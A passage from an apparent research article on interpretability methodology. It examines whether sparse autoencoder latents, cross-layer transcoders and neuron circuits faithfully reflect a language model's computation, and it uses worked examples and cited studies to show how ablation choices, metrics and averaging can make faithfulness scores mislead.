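
These scores are too close to show whether an SAE has learned the model's real features. A latent may be easy to describe because its input weights have learned to detect a common pattern, even if its output direction is random.

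However, the baselines are not completely random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction, as in the test for neuron-aligned latents, so the restricted version could have learned a good deal. The experiments also used SAEs on the residual stream, so they don't show how random transcoders would perform. But they are evidence that the usual tests are too easy, which weakens any claim that latents must be real because they are readable.

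### Shortcuts in cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders have a further problem, because a latent in an early layer can directly supply the output of many later layers. According to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026), this can make a computation with several steps appear to have only one.

One small model was built to check whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only first-layer latents. A graph of those latents would show a direct route from the inputs to the answer and omit the intermediate results, even though the model's second layer depends on them.

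The training objective encourages this kind of shortcut. In the version used by Ameisen and colleagues, the sparsity penalty for an active latent grows with the length of its output weights, taken as one vector across all layers. A latent with output weights of length 1 in each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents with output weights of length 1 have a total length of 4. Giving one early latent more outputs therefore adds less to the penalty than using a new latent in each layer.

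The shortcut can also make a graph easier to understand. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen, and the cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer. If the model was only strengthening the same signal from layer to layer, the replacement loses little. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph did not show. Ameisen and colleagues note that the cross-layer graph would be unfaithful if the model really works this way.

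It is harder to tell how often this happens in real models, because their true steps are unknown. In two public cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that latents with more of their output weight in later layers were less similar to neurons (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would latents that correctly combine a feature built up over several layers, since no single neuron would contain the whole feature.

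## What does a high faithfulness score prove?

A faithfulness score of 1 proves that a circuit's units can produce the behaviour, on average, under one kind of ablation. It doesn't prove that the full model produces the behaviour in the same way, because a circuit, like a cross-layer transcoder, can match the model's outputs while skipping some of the model's steps.

### What replaces the ablated units

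Which units a circuit needs depends on what replaces the units left out. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion, where the model has to continue a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string. The prompts come in pairs that share a variable name, and the name varies between pairs.

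When the ablated units take their values from the other prompt in the pair, the units that copy the variable's name keep the right value. The circuit therefore seems complete even if it leaves them out. Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores this way, but the circuits were unsatisfying.

The table shows when a circuit has to include a unit that the behaviour depends on.

| How the unit's value varies | Others set to zero | Others set to their task average | Others take the paired prompt's values |
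|---|---|---|---|
| Same on every prompt | include | leave out | leave out |
| Differs between pairs but not within them | include | include | leave out |
| Differs within each pair | include | include | include |

The dataset used to compute the average also matters. Gao and colleagues average over general training text, so a unit that stays constant throughout the task may still be necessary if its value on the task differs from that average.

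Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons like those in the first row. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capitals. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' activations with their activations on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. These activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically varied by only 0.12 between questions, so they carried almost no information about which capital was correct. The 27% drop is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the neurons help to recall capitals.

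A stricter test, part of a method called causal scrubbing, gives each unit outside the circuit the value it takes on a random other text. Suppose one of these units adds 3 to the logit difference on half the prompts and subtracts 3 on the rest. Mean ablation replaces that contribution with its average, 0, which shifts the logit difference on each prompt by 3, but a random value can shift it by 6. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass than mean ablation, and acknowledge that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing.

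### The metric

A circuit can also do well on one metric and badly on another. Suppose that on every sentence, the correct verb's logit is higher than the incorrect verb's by 4.0 in the full model and by 0.4 in the circuit, and the two logits are equal when everything is ablated. The circuit has perfect accuracy but a faithfulness of only 0.1 by logit difference.

Conversely, if a circuit keeps the difference of 4.0 but gives "of" a higher logit than either verb, its faithfulness is 1 even though it would no longer produce a verb. KL divergence would reveal this because it compares the probabilities of all tokens.

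### Scores above 1 and errors that cancel

Suppose four neurons contribute +3, +2, +1 and −2 to the logit difference. The full model scores 4, and the empty circuit scores 0.

| Neurons in the circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| +3, +2 | 5 | 1.25 |
| +3, +2, +1 | 6 | 1.50 |
| +3, +2, +1, −2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| +3, +1 | 4 | 1.00 |

Adding only neurons that favour the correct verb raises the score to 1.50. Including the neuron that works against that verb brings the score back to 1. The last circuit has a perfect score but is worse, because it leaves out two neurons with effects of +2 and −2. Each neuron matters individually, but their effects cancel when both are ablated.

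Completeness doesn't reveal the problem. Without the +3 and +1 neurons, the other two add up to 0, which is also a perfect score. Whenever effects simply add up,

completeness = 1 − faithfulness

so the second score contains no new information. It helps only when units interact, as redundant pathways do.

One remedy is to ablate random subsets of the outside units, in addition to ablating all of them at once. If the outside units don't matter, every subset should leave the score near 1. In the example, ablating only the +2 neuron gives a score of 0.5, and ablating only the −2 neuron gives 1.5.

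Ranking units by absolute score also helps, because it keeps the ones that work against the answer. The 500-node agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues examined includes some of these, such as a neuron with a score of −0.138. The highest score in the circuit is 0.516.

Errors can also cancel between prompts. Suppose the full model's logit for the correct verb is 4 higher than for the incorrect verb on every sentence, and a circuit gives the same logits except that it adds 5 to every singular verb. The circuit's logit difference is 9 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, so it gets every plural sentence wrong. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the average logit difference is still 4 and faithfulness is 1, and the same would be true for a bias of any size.

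Averaging the absolute differences between the circuit and the model across sentences would give 5 and reveal the error. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's score would hide it, because the benchmark averages over prompts before taking the absolute value.

### One circuit for many prompts

Averaging also affects which units enter the circuit. A neuron with an effect of 2.0 on one prompt in twenty has the same average as a neuron with an effect of 0.1 on every prompt. A circuit for a whole task can therefore combine neurons that the model never uses together.

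Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much circuits vary from prompt to prompt. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of units as that example's circuit. They calculated the share of each circuit's units that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. For attention heads and whole MLP layers, the median share was 88.6% with integrated gradients and 78.4% with RelP. For neurons, it was 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

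These neuron circuits contained 10% of the neurons, or at least 22,000. Most of those neurons probably have small effects, so their ranks can easily change. The share remained much lower for neurons than for larger components at every circuit size tested, but even the smallest neuron circuits had over 2,000 neurons, so the result may not apply to the top 200.

The few neurons that did recur were usually important for their own task. Ablating them lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. On Gemma-2-2B, SAE latents recurred only slightly more often than neurons and were about as specific to their tasks, so latents don't solve this problem.

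Even variants of one task can give different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants and found that each circuit remained faithful on the other variant's prompts in only 43 pairs. Subject-verb agreement may be more uniform than most tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that Gemma 2B uses much the same agreement circuit in English and Spanish.

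### Why the smallest circuit can mislead

Gao and colleagues tried to make neurons easier to understand without learning latents. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 tasks, they trained a mask that switched nodes on or off, looking for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15.

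The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or double quote. One of its neurons detects quotes, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head moves the answer to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues had evidence besides the score. Deleting a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance. Their analysis of another circuit showed that the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. From this, they correctly predicted that the full model would fail on very long nested lists.

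In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but there were four signs that the circuits were unfaithful:

- Pruning found a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
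- One pronoun circuit had lost an important attention pattern. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token, and it works only because the values it moves are large on names and close to zero elsewhere.
- Some nodes had different roles in the circuit and the full model. For example, one node had negative activations on female names in the circuit but positive activations on male names in the full model. Another detected questions only in the circuit.
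- Many circuits generalised differently from the model. The task was to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him", and the prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many circuits were almost always wrong. A circuit that outputs the opposite of the second name's gender would behave this way.

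The nonsense task is the most worrying because it shows that pruning can create a behaviour the full model doesn't have. However, most of these experiments used zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, so the results don't directly refute their circuits. The researcher chose zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task.

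Part of the problem may come from normalisation. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the correct answer, and the rest of the residual stream is a perpendicular vector of length 50. Normalisation rescales the whole stream to length 1, so its component in the answer direction becomes 10 / √(10² + 50²), or about 0.20. If pruning leaves two of the ten nodes and shrinks the perpendicular vector to length 10, the component is 2 / √(2² + 10²), also about 0.20, so the two nodes appear to have the same effect as all ten.

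When the researcher froze the normalisation scaling at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalisation isn't the only problem.

Gao and colleagues had already called mean ablation an imperfect measure. They argued that putting a model in an unnatural state should harm its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible for a random ablation, but a search over many masks can find the ones that help. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes the validation as having "considerable rigor" and doesn't mention the critique, although that machine learning conference was held after the replication.

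Arora and colleagues rank neurons by attribution and don't search for combinations that lower the loss, so their neuron circuits are probably less prone to this problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, trained masks gave much smaller circuits than attribution did. That difference could come partly from a better search and partly from exploiting the ablation.

### Stability under new prompts and settings

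In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested whether circuit discovery gives consistent results. They repeatedly drew random samples from the same prompts and found a circuit for each sample. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. For example, two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54.

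The average overlap was 0.56 across three models and three tasks, including subject-verb agreement. This is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Changing the settings could lower the overlap even further. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts, but the overlap between these circuits was only 0.09.

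But some of these circuits were poor. The circuits for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had at most 33 connections, and the agreement circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on about three quarters of the prompts. A larger, more faithful circuit might be more stable. The overlap also counts weak and strong connections equally, so the strong connections could be stable even if the weak ones are not.

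The attribution method also contributes to the instability. In GPT-2 Small, a connection's exact effect varied between prompts by about half its average size, and attribution patching often made the variation larger than the average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that the CEAP method gives circuits at least as stable as those from EAP-IG, with similar faithfulness.

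Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an overlap of only 0.16 on the same task. So when Arora and colleagues switched from integrated gradients to RelP, they may have obtained largely different neurons as well as a smaller circuit.

### Different circuits with the same score

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same task. They trained masks on GPT-2 with a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. For indirect object identification, they found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Both gave the right name every time, and removing either one left the model with about 46% accuracy.

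Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for a task coexist in the model's normal operation. But the search may instead have assembled a new mechanism from parts that the model uses for other things. Removing the first circuit makes the model fail the task, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections and most of the model remain. So the second circuit must either depend on the 96 connections it shares with the first or work only when most other connections are switched off.

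Without training a mask, Yavuz found a similar lack of uniqueness in neurons. The answer to one riddle about *The Lion King* was "Scar", which the model could reach by first identifying Simba. When Yavuz gave 12 neurons the activations they had on a question whose answer was "Simba", the model answered "Simba" to the riddle. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 riddles. For 17 of those riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

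These subsets need not be separate mechanisms. If the model prefers "Scar" by 1.0 and each of the 12 neurons lowers this preference by 0.6, any two of them change the answer. The results fit this explanation, since non-overlapping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles where the preference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern is tentative.

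### Testing a circuit against alternatives

A statistical test can show whether a circuit's score is better than chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes tests of whether a circuit performs like the full model, contains everything critical to the task, and is as small as possible. A test compares the circuit with a reference group, such as random circuits. If a circuit of 200 neurons is more faithful than all of 999 random circuits of the same size, the p-value is 1/1,000.

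A circuit chosen by attribution can easily beat random ones. Yavuz's 12 neurons for the capitals also had a much larger effect than random neurons, although they carried almost no information about the answer. A better comparison would be with circuits that the same method finds for nonsense tasks. If those were as small and as faithful as the real circuit, the real circuit's score would mean little.

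### What would make the comparison fair?

Cancelling errors, scores above 1 and differences between prompts can complicate faithfulness scores for both neurons and latents. The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more for neurons. A latent with an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05, so both methods replace its activation with nearly the same value. For a neuron that stays near 2.5, the two replacement values differ by about 2.5. Almost all neurons are also active on every token, so there are more units outside the circuit whose effects could cancel.

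Latents have problems that neurons don't: error nodes, sudden changes in which latents a TopK SAE selects, and dictionaries that differ between training runs.

A fair comparison of neurons and latents would use the same model, prompts, attribution method and metric for both, intervene on the same parts of the model, and treat normalisation the same way throughout. It would repeat the test with ablated activations replaced by zeros, by averages and by values from random prompts. It would also test latent circuits with and without their error nodes, and report errors on individual prompts and the overlap between circuits from resampled data. A nonsense task would show how small a circuit each type of unit allows when there is no real behaviour to find.

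Arora and colleagues met several of these conditions, but they allowed error nodes in the latent circuits. They also averaged over prompts before calculating faithfulness, so opposite errors on different sentences could cancel out.
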